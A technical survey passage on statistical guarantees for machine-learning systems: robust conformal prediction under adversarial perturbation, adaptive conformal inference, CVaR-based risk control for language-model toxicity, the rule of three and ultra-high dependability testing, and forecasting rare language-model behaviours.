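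The method does not prove the bound, because it estimates L from the slope at the image itself, and confidence can change more steeply nearby. The sampling margin also does not limit how many right answers an attacker can turn into wrong ones. Even where the bound held, it was often loose. For the older network on the familiar data, it differed from the observed calibration error by an average of 0.44 to 0.59, depending on the attack.

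### Prediction sets that withstand small changes

Conformal prediction sets also lose their guarantee under attack, because an altered input is no longer exchangeable with the calibration data. A robust method restores the guarantee by adding every answer that would be in the set for some input within distance r of the altered one. If the attack moved the input by at most r, the original input is among these, so the enlarged set contains the true answer whenever the original set did.

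*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) computes the enlarged sets with software that proves limits on a network's outputs. It compares the results with those of an earlier method based on smoothing, whose original proof ignored the error from using a limited number of noisy copies. Once corrected for that error, the older method put every possible label in every set. All the sets in the table are for attacked images and have a coverage target of 90%.

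| Images | Labels | Distance r | Ordinary sets: coverage, mean size | Corrected smoothing: mean size | Verified sets: coverage, mean size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.03 | 87.8%, 1.7 | 10 | 98.6%, 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.02 | 89.0%, 6.7 | 100 | 97.1%, 22.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.02 | 88.6%, 38.2 | 200 | 95.8%, 72.5 |

At these tiny distances, the attacks reduced ordinary coverage by only one or two points, while protection made the sets two to three times as large. The verified sets' coverage exceeds its target because the software computes conservative limits. Protection mattered more in a simulated game with moving agents, where the task was to predict the total reward. An attack lowered the coverage of ordinary intervals to 74.5%, while verified intervals still had 98.5% coverage and were 1.7 times as long. The approach works on small and medium-sized networks,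 but on large ones exact verification takes too long and faster methods give limits too loose to be useful.

Later smoothing methods handle distances around ten times as large. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) include a label if its score reaches a fixed threshold in at least a share p of the noisy copies. To allow for an attack, they use the smoothing formula to lower the required share. With p = 0.6, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, it falls from 60% of the copies to 40%. On CIFAR-10, their method produced small sets with about 150 copies per image, while the previous best method's sets grew sharply with fewer than 2,000. At the tiny distances that Jeary and colleagues used, the new sets were about half the size of theirs.

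In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) use only one noisy copy of each calibration image and each new image, and calibrate to a stricter target. With noise of σ = 0.5, 90% coverage under attack requires a target of 96.3% for an attack radius of r = 0.25 and 98.9% for r = 0.5. On ImageNet with a large model, this method took under three minutes for 5,000 images, while the previous method took almost six hours with 128 copies of each image. The two methods gave sets of similar size.

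This saving weakens the guarantee. With the earlier methods, if the set for the original image contains the true label, the set for the altered image does too. The one-copy method guarantees coverage only on average over the random noise, and an attacker can break that guarantee if the noise is fixed. An operator therefore has to draw fresh noise that the attacker cannot predict.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also apply their method to street scenes. The system marks every part of an image that may contain a pedestrian and should miss at most 15% of the pedestrian pixels on average. Pedestrians made up 1.6% of the average image, but the ordinary method marked 18.9% of it, and the robust version, for r = 0.06, marked 25.2%. Both methods marked too much of the image for a car to brake for every marked area and still drive normally.

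### Why the bounds carry over poorly to text

A small distance between images usually means they show the same thing. Text has no comparable measure. Adding "not" to a question can reverse the right answer, while a complete rewording can leave it unchanged. Researchers can instead certify a model against a list of permitted edits, such as replacing up to three words with listed synonyms. But an attacker who can write to a chatbot can add whole paragraphs, which no such list covers. Even twenty added tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

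Noise is harder to use on text than on images. Slight noise leaves the subject of a photograph recognisable, but replacing random words in a question may remove one that the answer depends on. Smoothing a large language model's confidence score would also require running the model many times per question, and verification software cannot handle networks of that size. Kim and Kang found that the scores change a lot even without an attacker, when only the prompt is changed.

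### When the data change

Small-perturbation bounds also give no protection when the inputs themselves change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Specialists call this distribution shift. As long as each input's own chance of a right answer stays the same, the selection formula still applies. Let w be the factor by which an input has become more or less common. The accuracy at score s is then

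s + Cov(w, Y | s) / E[w | s].

If hard questions become more common but the score fully reflects their difficulty, more answers get low scores and the threshold still works. If the questions that become more common are harder than others with the same score, accuracy above the threshold falls. When no input at score s becomes more than k times as common relative to the average at that score, the error rate at that score is at most k(1 − s). The same limit applies to any subset that makes up 1/k of the answers with that score.

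Thresholds can transfer badly, as Jev's results on examination questions and diagnostic cases showed in the first section. Recalibrating on old data may not fix this. Ovadia and colleagues compared many methods in 2019 and found that rescaling scores on ordinary validation data worked well on similar test data but much less well as the test data shifted further from it. Combining several separately trained networks held up better.

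The formula also fails if the right answers change, as when a drug's recommended dose is revised. The inputs may look the same, so an operator can detect the change only by checking whether new answers are correct. At a score of 0.99, the operator must check roughly 800 answers to have an 80% chance of noticing that the error rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

### Calibration on any sequence

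If answers are checked for correctness soon after they are given, a system can keep correcting its confidence scores without assuming anything about how the data change. In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes and knows the forecasting method.

The forecaster has to randomize its scores. If the opponent could predict each score, they could make the answer wrong whenever the score was 0.5 or more and right whenever it was lower. Every score would then be off by at least 0.5.

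A later, simpler construction by Foster shows how randomness solves the problem. The forecaster uses only the scores 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each score, it keeps a running total of the bias, which is the sum of the scores given minus the number of correct answers.

1. If some score has a total bias of zero, the forecaster uses it.
2. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring scores of which the lower has been underconfident and the higher overconfident, because 0 can never be overconfident and 1 can never be underconfident.
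3. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with the more biased one less likely. If 0.6 has a total bias of −2 and 0.7 has a total bias of +1, it gives 0.6 with probability 1/3 and 0.7 with probability 2/3.

With these probabilities, a right answer and a wrong answer have the same expected effect on the sum of the squared biases, apart from a small random term, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing between them. A finer grid reduces the remaining error. With a suitable grid, the ECE after T answers is about 1/T^(1/3), ignoring constants, so reaching an ECE of 0.01 takes about a million answers.

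This forecaster does not use the questions as input. If a system alternates between right and wrong answers, a constant score of 0.5 is calibrated, even though every error is easy to predict. The guarantee is also an average over time, so the errors at a high score can all come in the same week.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès applied the same approach to prediction sets in 2021. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, starts with a target error rate a and adjusts a working rate aₜ after each input:

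aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(a − mₜ),

where mₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a step size. The system builds each set as if aₜ were the permitted error rate. After a miss, aₜ falls and the sets grow. After a success, it rises a little and the sets shrink.

The guarantee takes only a few steps to prove. When aₜ falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so aₜ rises again. When aₜ exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so aₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Over T inputs, its total change is γ times the difference between T · a and the number of misses, which gives

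|share of misses − a| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a = a₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the share of misses after T inputs is guaranteed to be within 191/T of the target, which comes to 0.01 after 19,100 inputs. This holds for any sequence of inputs, exchangeable or not.

But the misses can come in one long run. Suppose the system first receives about 3,800 easy inputs and every set contains the true answer. Over that period the working rate rises from 0.05 to 1, and the sets shrink until they are nearly empty. If the inputs suddenly become hard, the system can miss more than 200 times in a row before its sets again contain every possible answer. The share of misses over the whole period is still only about 5%. A larger step size shortens such runs but makes the sets fluctuate more. The bound also limits how far the miss rate can fall below 5%, so even a perfect model would end up missing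 5% of the time, because its sets would keep shrinking until some were empty.

The trick from the previous section, listing every possible answer 95% of the time and none the other 5%, also achieves 95% coverage on any sequence. Adaptive conformal inference can behave in nearly the same way when γ = 1. Each miss makes the next 19 sets contain every possible answer, so an opponent who makes every informative set miss still causes only one miss in 20. Long-run coverage therefore does not show that a method provides any useful information.

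In 2022, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues ruled out the trick of reaching 95% coverage by mixing sets that list every answer with empty sets. They required the right coverage separately for each threshold that the method uses, as well as within chosen groups. Sets that list everything are right 100% of the time and empty sets never are, so neither meets the 95% requirement. Similar updates can control other losses, including the average of the worst ones. All these guarantees are averages over time, and the basic methods need feedback on whether each answer was right before they can adjust. A weather service knows by the next day whether it rained, but a hospital may wait months to learn that a diagnosis was wrong. Later adjustments also can't help a patient who dies from the first serious error.

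## Measuring and limiting the worst outcomes

Calibration and coverage guarantees count errors without regard to how much harm each one does. Limiting harm requires assigning a loss to each outcome and choosing which property of those losses to limit. The mean is the usual choice, but rare disasters barely change it. Risk managers in finance have long used two measures of the worst outcomes instead.

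### Value at risk and CVaR

Let L be the loss in a case and β a level such as 0.95. The value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a share β of cases do not exceed:

VaR = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ β.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst 1 − β of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, made it practical to work with by writing it as a minimum over a cut-off c:

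CVaR = min over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − β) }.

The table compares three systems with the same mean loss.

| Losses | Mean | VaR at 95% | CVaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 in every case | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.2 in 5% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

VaR makes the second system look safer than the first, because 99% of its cases have no loss. If its rare loss were 1,000 instead of 1, its VaR would still be 0, but its CVaR over the worst 5% would be 200. CVaR is never below VaR, so a limit on CVaR also limits VaR.

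The CVaR over the worst 5% is the highest mean loss in any group that makes up at least 5% of cases. A limit on it therefore caps the mean loss in every such group, including those nobody has identified. If every error counts as a loss of 1 and every correct answer as 0, this CVaR is the error rate divided by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1, which matches the earlier limit on errors within a subset. Limiting CVaR is then the same as requiring a lower error rate, so it adds something only when some errors cause larger losses than others.

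### Conformal risk control

The methods for limiting CVaR build on one that limits the mean. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended split conformal prediction from missed answers to any loss with a known ceiling B. The operator has n labelled cases and a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises, for example by enlarging its prediction sets. The method picks the smallest λ for which

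(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ a,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss in case i and a is the target. The extra B stands for the new case, as if it had the largest possible loss. With 99 labelled cases, a ceiling of 1 and a target of 0.1, the observed losses may add up to at most 9. If the cases are exchangeable and more caution never increases a loss, the expected loss in the new case is at most a.

In one test, a model marked polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. With 1,000 labelled images and a target mean loss of 0.1, the mean loss over 1,000 random splits was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. But a system that completely misses one polyp in ten and marks the others perfectly would meet this target.

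More caution can sometimes do harm, as when a stricter filter deletes a true warning about a drug. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when this happens, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, the maximum possible loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that if the operator uses n cases to choose among m settings, the expected loss exceeds the target by an amount on the order of √(log(m)/n). For 100 settings and 1,000 cases, that is about 0.07, ignoring constants. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases a guarantee on stability, meaning that the chosen setting changes little when one case is left out.

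Limiting the loss on answered questions can also mean leaving many questions unanswered. Suppose a system's mean loss is μ, its largest loss is M, and it answers a share p of questions with a mean loss of at most a. Then μ ≤ a · p + M(1 − p), so it must decline at least (μ − a)/(M − a) of them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applies this to a 72-billion-parameter model that picks out names in news text. Its mean loss is 0.24, so it must decline at least 15.6% of inputs to meet a target of 0.10. For a 3-billion-parameter model with a mean loss of 0.42, the minimum is 35.6%. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another where the mean loss was above the target, the method missed the target in 14 of 16 cases.

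An operator can pass the difficult questions to a second model instead. In Overman and Bayati's *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), a cheap or helpful model answers if its first choice scores far enough above the alternatives. Otherwise, a more careful model chooses among the close contenders. Conformal risk control sets the required lead. The loss is calculated from the careful model's own scores, so the guarantee doesn't cover any harm that this model fails to recognise.

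### Conformal tail risk control

Angelopoulos and colleagues also showed how to limit VaR, by counting a loss of 1 whenever the original loss exceeds the target. They left CVaR as an open problem. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, limit it for text from a language model, using a cheap automatic scorer and a set of human ratings:

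1. For each of n calibration prompts, the model writes many responses. People rate how harmful each one is, and the automatic scorer rates it too.
2. For each possible threshold, software keeps the responses that the automatic scorer rates below it and records the worst human rating among them. If none are left, the system declines to answer, and the loss is 0.
3. Software computes the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts and adds a margin for sampling error.
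4. The operator picks the highest threshold at which this total meets the target, provided that every lower threshold meets it too.
5. For a new prompt, the model writes responses until one scores below the threshold.

Because step 2 uses the worst rating, the limit holds whichever of the remaining responses the system shows. The guarantee holds even if the automatic scorer is inaccurate, because the human ratings determine the threshold. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the calibration data yield a threshold that keeps CVaR within the target. The main version of the method guarantees this only as the sample size approaches infinity, but two more cautious versions guarantee it for any sample size.

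The experiments used 10,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic text, with 40 responses to each from Llama 2 7B, an older open model. The toxicity classifier Detoxify stood in for human raters, and versions of it retrained on biased data served as the automatic scorer. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, depending on the version. The targets for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of cases ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, Chen and colleagues calculated that leaving out the most toxic 10% of responses would bring the CVaR to about 0.36, and leaving out 20% would bring it to about 0.14.

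All three versions kept the CVaR within its target on new prompts. The main version came closest to the target and needed the fewest responses per prompt, and its advantage grew as the tail narrowed. The average number of responses the model writes for a prompt is 1 divided by the chance that a response passes, so if one response in 50 passes, it writes 50. Stricter targets raised this number, and better agreement between the two scorers lowered it.

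Even the strictest of these limits is loose for dangerous uses. A CVaR of 0.15 over the worst 10% allows maximally toxic responses to 1.5% of prompts. The method also treats declining to answer as harmless, but this may harm someone asking about an overdose.

### Conformal risk training

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, found a shorter way to control CVaR. In the formula above, CVaR is a minimum over c, so any fixed c gives a value at least as high. If the operator fixes c before looking at the calibration data, the expression

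c + max(L − c, 0) / (1 − β)

is an ordinary loss whose mean is at least the CVaR. Conformal risk control can limit this mean, and that limits the CVaR too. Unlike the 95% guarantee of Chen and colleagues, this one averages over possible calibration sets.

The new loss has a much higher ceiling. For the worst 1%, with c = 0, an original ceiling of 1 becomes 100. A target of 0.1 then requires at least 999 calibration cases, even if none of them shows any loss. This version allows the ceiling to fall as the system becomes more cautious, which can lower the requirement.

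A threshold set after training can also make a system much less useful. In the polyp task, limiting missed polyp pixels to 1% raised the false-positive rate on healthy pixels to as much as 80%. Language models have a related problem. Their training usually maximises average reward, and *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that this does too little to control rare harmful outputs.

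Yeh and colleagues therefore train the model with the limit in place. They split each small batch of training examples in two, use one half to set the threshold and the other to measure performance, and adjust the model to perform well at that threshold. After training, they set the final threshold using fresh data. On the polyp images, where the limit applied to the mean loss, this method reduced false positives by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the target.

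One test of conditional value at risk (CVaR) used a battery that buys and sells electricity according to a model's price forecasts. The setting λ scaled all trades up or down, and the limit applied to average financial losses over the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of days. Every method met its targets, but conformal risk training improved the average result by 7.2% to 22.6% compared with imposing the limit after training.

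Applying the limit to a smaller share of the worst days lowered the average result, which combines profit with allowances for battery wear and flexibility. With a limit of 10 imposed after training, the average was 35.6 when the limit covered the worst 10% of days, 21.5 for the worst 5%, and 9.0 for the worst 1%.

### Controlling CVaR against an opponent

Both methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration data. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop this assumption. In each round t, the system sets a threshold λₜ, and an opponent who knows it decides how much loss each threshold would cause. The system suffers the loss Rₜ and then updates two numbers. One is cₜ, a running estimate of where the tail begins. The other is the threshold:

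λₜ₊₁ = λₜ − γ(cₜ + max(Rₜ − cₜ, 0)/(1 − β) − a),

where γ is a step size. A large loss lowers the threshold, so the system becomes more cautious, much as adaptive conformal inference enlarges its sets after a miss. The losses must have a known ceiling, and the system needs a safe option, such as declining to answer.

The CVaR over all T rounds is then at most a + C/√T, where C does not depend on the opponent's actions. For an ordinary mean, the excess typically shrinks faster, as 1/T. Chen and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the difficulty of learning about a tail from rare events. Because the constants in the proof are large, the bound needs many rounds to approach the target. With the settings of their toxicity test, which limited the worst 15%, it comes within 0.01 of the target after about three million rounds. For the worst 5%, this takes about 150 million rounds.

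The method did better in practice than the bound suggests. In the toxicity test, Llama 3.2 3B generated the responses, Detoxify again rated them in place of people, and the sampling became steadily more toxic. The CVaR settled near its target of 0.1, while a fixed threshold calibrated on the first 1,000 samples was far too strict.

The guarantee covers the run as a whole, so a single period can be much worse. Suppose a run has 100,000 rounds and a target of 0.1 for the worst 5%. The target allows 500 losses of 1 if all other losses are 0. If all 500 occur within the same 10,000 rounds, the CVaR for that period is 1. The updates make such a cluster less likely, since one maximal loss in the toxicity test could lower the threshold by up to a third of its range, but they come only after the loss. In a second test, on a portfolio of shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025, the CVaR over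 180-day windows rose during the 2008 financial crisis and again after 2020. Chen and colleagues use these windows only to diagnose local behaviour, and their theorem does not limit the CVaR within them.

### Objections to CVaR

CVaR is still an average, although over fewer cases. In the first table, the second and third systems have the same CVaR over the worst 5%, but only the second ever causes a loss of 1. CVaR over the worst 1% distinguishes them, but detecting a rarer disaster would require a still narrower tail. Chen and colleagues prefer CVaR to VaR because VaR ignores how large the losses beyond its cut-off are. That is a good reason to prefer CVaR, but it doesn't make CVaR a limit on the worst single case.

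CVaR also requires a numerical scale of harm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that text with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic at work but acceptable in historical research. For simplicity, they assume that ratings have a maximum, which they consider reasonable because rating scales usually do. They note that a more complicated proof could relax this assumption. But an insult and instructions that lead to a death could both get the top rating, so a maximum rating doesn't limit the harm. In the battery test, Yeh and colleagues based their maximum loss on the largest losses in the training and validation data, so a larger loss in use would invalidate the guarantee.

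Small changes in the data can also have a large effect on the CVaR. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that shifting losses by an average of w can change the CVaR by up to w divided by the tail's share of cases. For the worst 5%, an average shift of 0.01 can raise the CVaR by up to 0.2. Chen and colleagues suggest reweighting the calibration data when the mix of prompts changes, but leave that to future work.

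The hardest problem is the shortage of data on the worst cases, since a sample of 1,000 has only ten in the worst 1%. Suppose a system causes a loss of 1 in one case in a thousand and no loss otherwise. Its CVaR over the worst 1% is 0.1, but 37% of samples of 1,000 contain no loss at all. From such a sample, the main version of conformal tail risk control would estimate both the CVaR and its margin of error as 0. Yeh and colleagues' method adds one imaginary case with the maximum loss, so it would give 100/1,001, or about 0.1.

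The simpler of the two cautious versions avoids the false reassurance, but it needs far more data to give a useful limit. At 95% confidence, it treats the top 4.3% of a sample of 1,000 as if they had the maximum loss. That includes all of the worst 1%, so its limit for that group is simply the maximum loss. Reducing the 4.3% to 0.1% would take about 1.8 million cases. Chen and colleagues reply that the cautious versions are needlessly strict because they cover every possible weighting of the tail at once, while theirs is tailored to one. That explains why theirs is less strict, but its margin relies on a large-sample approximation, which is least trustworthy when few cases fall in the tail.

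## Estimating failures too rare to see in testing

A limit on CVaR is hard to check when the worst losses are so rare that the sample contains none. A run of tests without a failure puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but halving that bound requires roughly twice as many tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean tests, one sets this chance to 5%:

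(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. At any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n trials would have been above 95%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can rule out only disaster rates above 3%, with 95% confidence.

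Showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 4.7 million tests. The system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If it fails exactly once in a million cases, it has only a 5% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 28 million cases.

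The same arithmetic applies to confidence scores. Suppose an operator wants to accept answers scored 0.9999 without review. To confirm that the error rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 marked answers with that score, all of them correct. Confirming that rate for a particular group takes about 30,000 such answers from that group.

### Failure rates that engineers have to meet

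Requirements in safety-critical engineering are often far stricter. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives examples from aircraft and trains, and *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) adds two British nuclear reactors. The table includes the upper limits for the strictest of the four levels in IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The last column applies the rule of three.

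| System | Highest permitted failure rate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical processor for urban trains | 10⁻¹² per hour | 340 million years |
| Critical systems in civil aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 340,000 years |
| IEC 61508, strictest level, continuous operation | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 34,000 years |
| Protection system for the UK's EPR reactor | 10⁻⁹ per demand | 3 billion demands |
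| Protection system for the Sizewell B reactor | 10⁻⁷ per demand | 30 million demands |
| IEC 61508, strictest level, action on demand | 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands |

The aircraft figure is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system failing at 10⁻⁹ per hour still has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. When they wrote, the requirement excluded software faults because regulators had found no trustworthy way to quantify them. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

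### Why testing alone cannot establish such rates

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA took as their target a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of 1.1 million years before it fails. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure still takes 114 years on average. They then examined two ways to reduce the testing needed.

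One method is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, the ten-hour target requires a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The program would reach that after 23 fixes if the trend continued, but the 23rd bug would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the experiment's five other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

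The other is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Testers can measure a rate of one in a million, so if failures were independent, they could calculate the much lower joint rate without observing it. However, when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on the same million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts.

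Tests also cannot establish that versions fail independently when failure rates are very low. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in several billion hours, but the true rate might be once in ten million. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure in either case.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an evaluator should believe after a clean test. They model an evaluator who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of at least t more hours without one is then

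t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, its chance of surviving another t hours is 50% when t equals t₀. An even chance of surviving another billion hours therefore requires a billion hours without failure first. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another billion is one in a million. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and concludes that its median time to failure is a million hours must have essentially believed that before the test.

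Such a belief would need its own evidence, and a developer's record provides only a little. If a method has succeeded on all of n past projects, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it succeeds on the next one. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 8%. A mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini expect a combination of such evidence to support somewhat stronger claims, but still far from 10⁻⁹. Conservative Bayesian inference, a later approach, calculates how much a test without failures adds to a limited prior belief.

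Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that some engineers took this argument as a reason to reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-deception. Others used it to defend certifying aircraft software on good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between sets of practices means asking how often the systems that pass will fail, which is a question about probability. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what one can claim. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget for testing.

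Cheaper computing has since made very long simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation and the program that marks the results are reliable. If the marking program misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests with no detected failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n. No number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the program always misses.

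They advise designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on ultra-reliable software. British nuclear guidelines of the time never allowed safety-critical software a claimed failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, and plants used separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further.

### Forecasting from near misses

A model that passes a test without failing may still have come close to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses information about how close it came to estimate risks below the limit set by the rule of three. The method is based on a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's response to it shows a specified behaviour. If the behaviour is writing a particular sentence, software can calculate this probability by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. A single run of the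 model is therefore enough to calculate a probability such as 10⁻⁹, which would take billions of runs to estimate by sampling.

The forecast then extrapolates from the most dangerous test queries:

1. Software computes the elicitation probability p of each test query and converts it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative.
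3. Among n queries, the highest score should be close to the level that a share 1/n of queries exceed. Setting S = 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
4. Converting back gives the forecast for the worst query, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, ln S is almost linear far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this type, but it remains an assumption.

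In this model, ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast is that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
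| 100 | 10⁻⁹ (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.002 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.017 (forecast) |

In this example, 1,000 ordinary tests would almost certainly not trigger the behaviour, but a million queries should include one that triggers it about once in 60 tries.

The main experiment tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all now several generations old, on queries asking for dangerous information. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the dangerous direction, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries.

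The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets, and 86% were within a factor of ten when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000.

An operator may care more about the chance of at least one bad response among n queries, which is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. This chance can be high even if every query is fairly safe. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000. When Jones and colleagues forecast this chance from 1,000 queries, their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

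The probability of one exact sentence leaves out other wordings with the same content. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword indicating that content. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. This version takes much more compute because it needs 100 to 500 responses per query.

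Because the line depends on only ten queries, one unusual query can change the forecast considerably. The line also can't reflect a kind of input that the sample lacks. If one query in 100,000 belongs to a kind on which the model nearly always fails, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require generating that many. The method could in principle forecast confident errors if the behaviour were defined as a wrong answer with a confidence score above 0.99, but they did not test this.

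### Estimating the probability of a single output

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simpler problem whose answers they could check. The task was to estimate how often a random input makes a model output a given token. The models always output their highest-scoring token, so all the randomness comes from the input. Wu and Hilton used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, then chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs, too few to expect the chosen token to appear even once.

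Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare output by drawing inputs from a distribution that makes the output more common, then correcting for the change. If one in a million inputs causes the output, and the new distribution makes those inputs 100,000 times as common, they make up 10% of samples. Weighting each of them by 1/100,000 brings the estimate back to one in a million.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the numbers inside the network. Its main version splits the final internal state for each input into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 observed states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but the way the states are split ensures only that they are uncorrelated.

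Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a random-looking value derived from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton therefore still favour research on methods that use a model's internal states.

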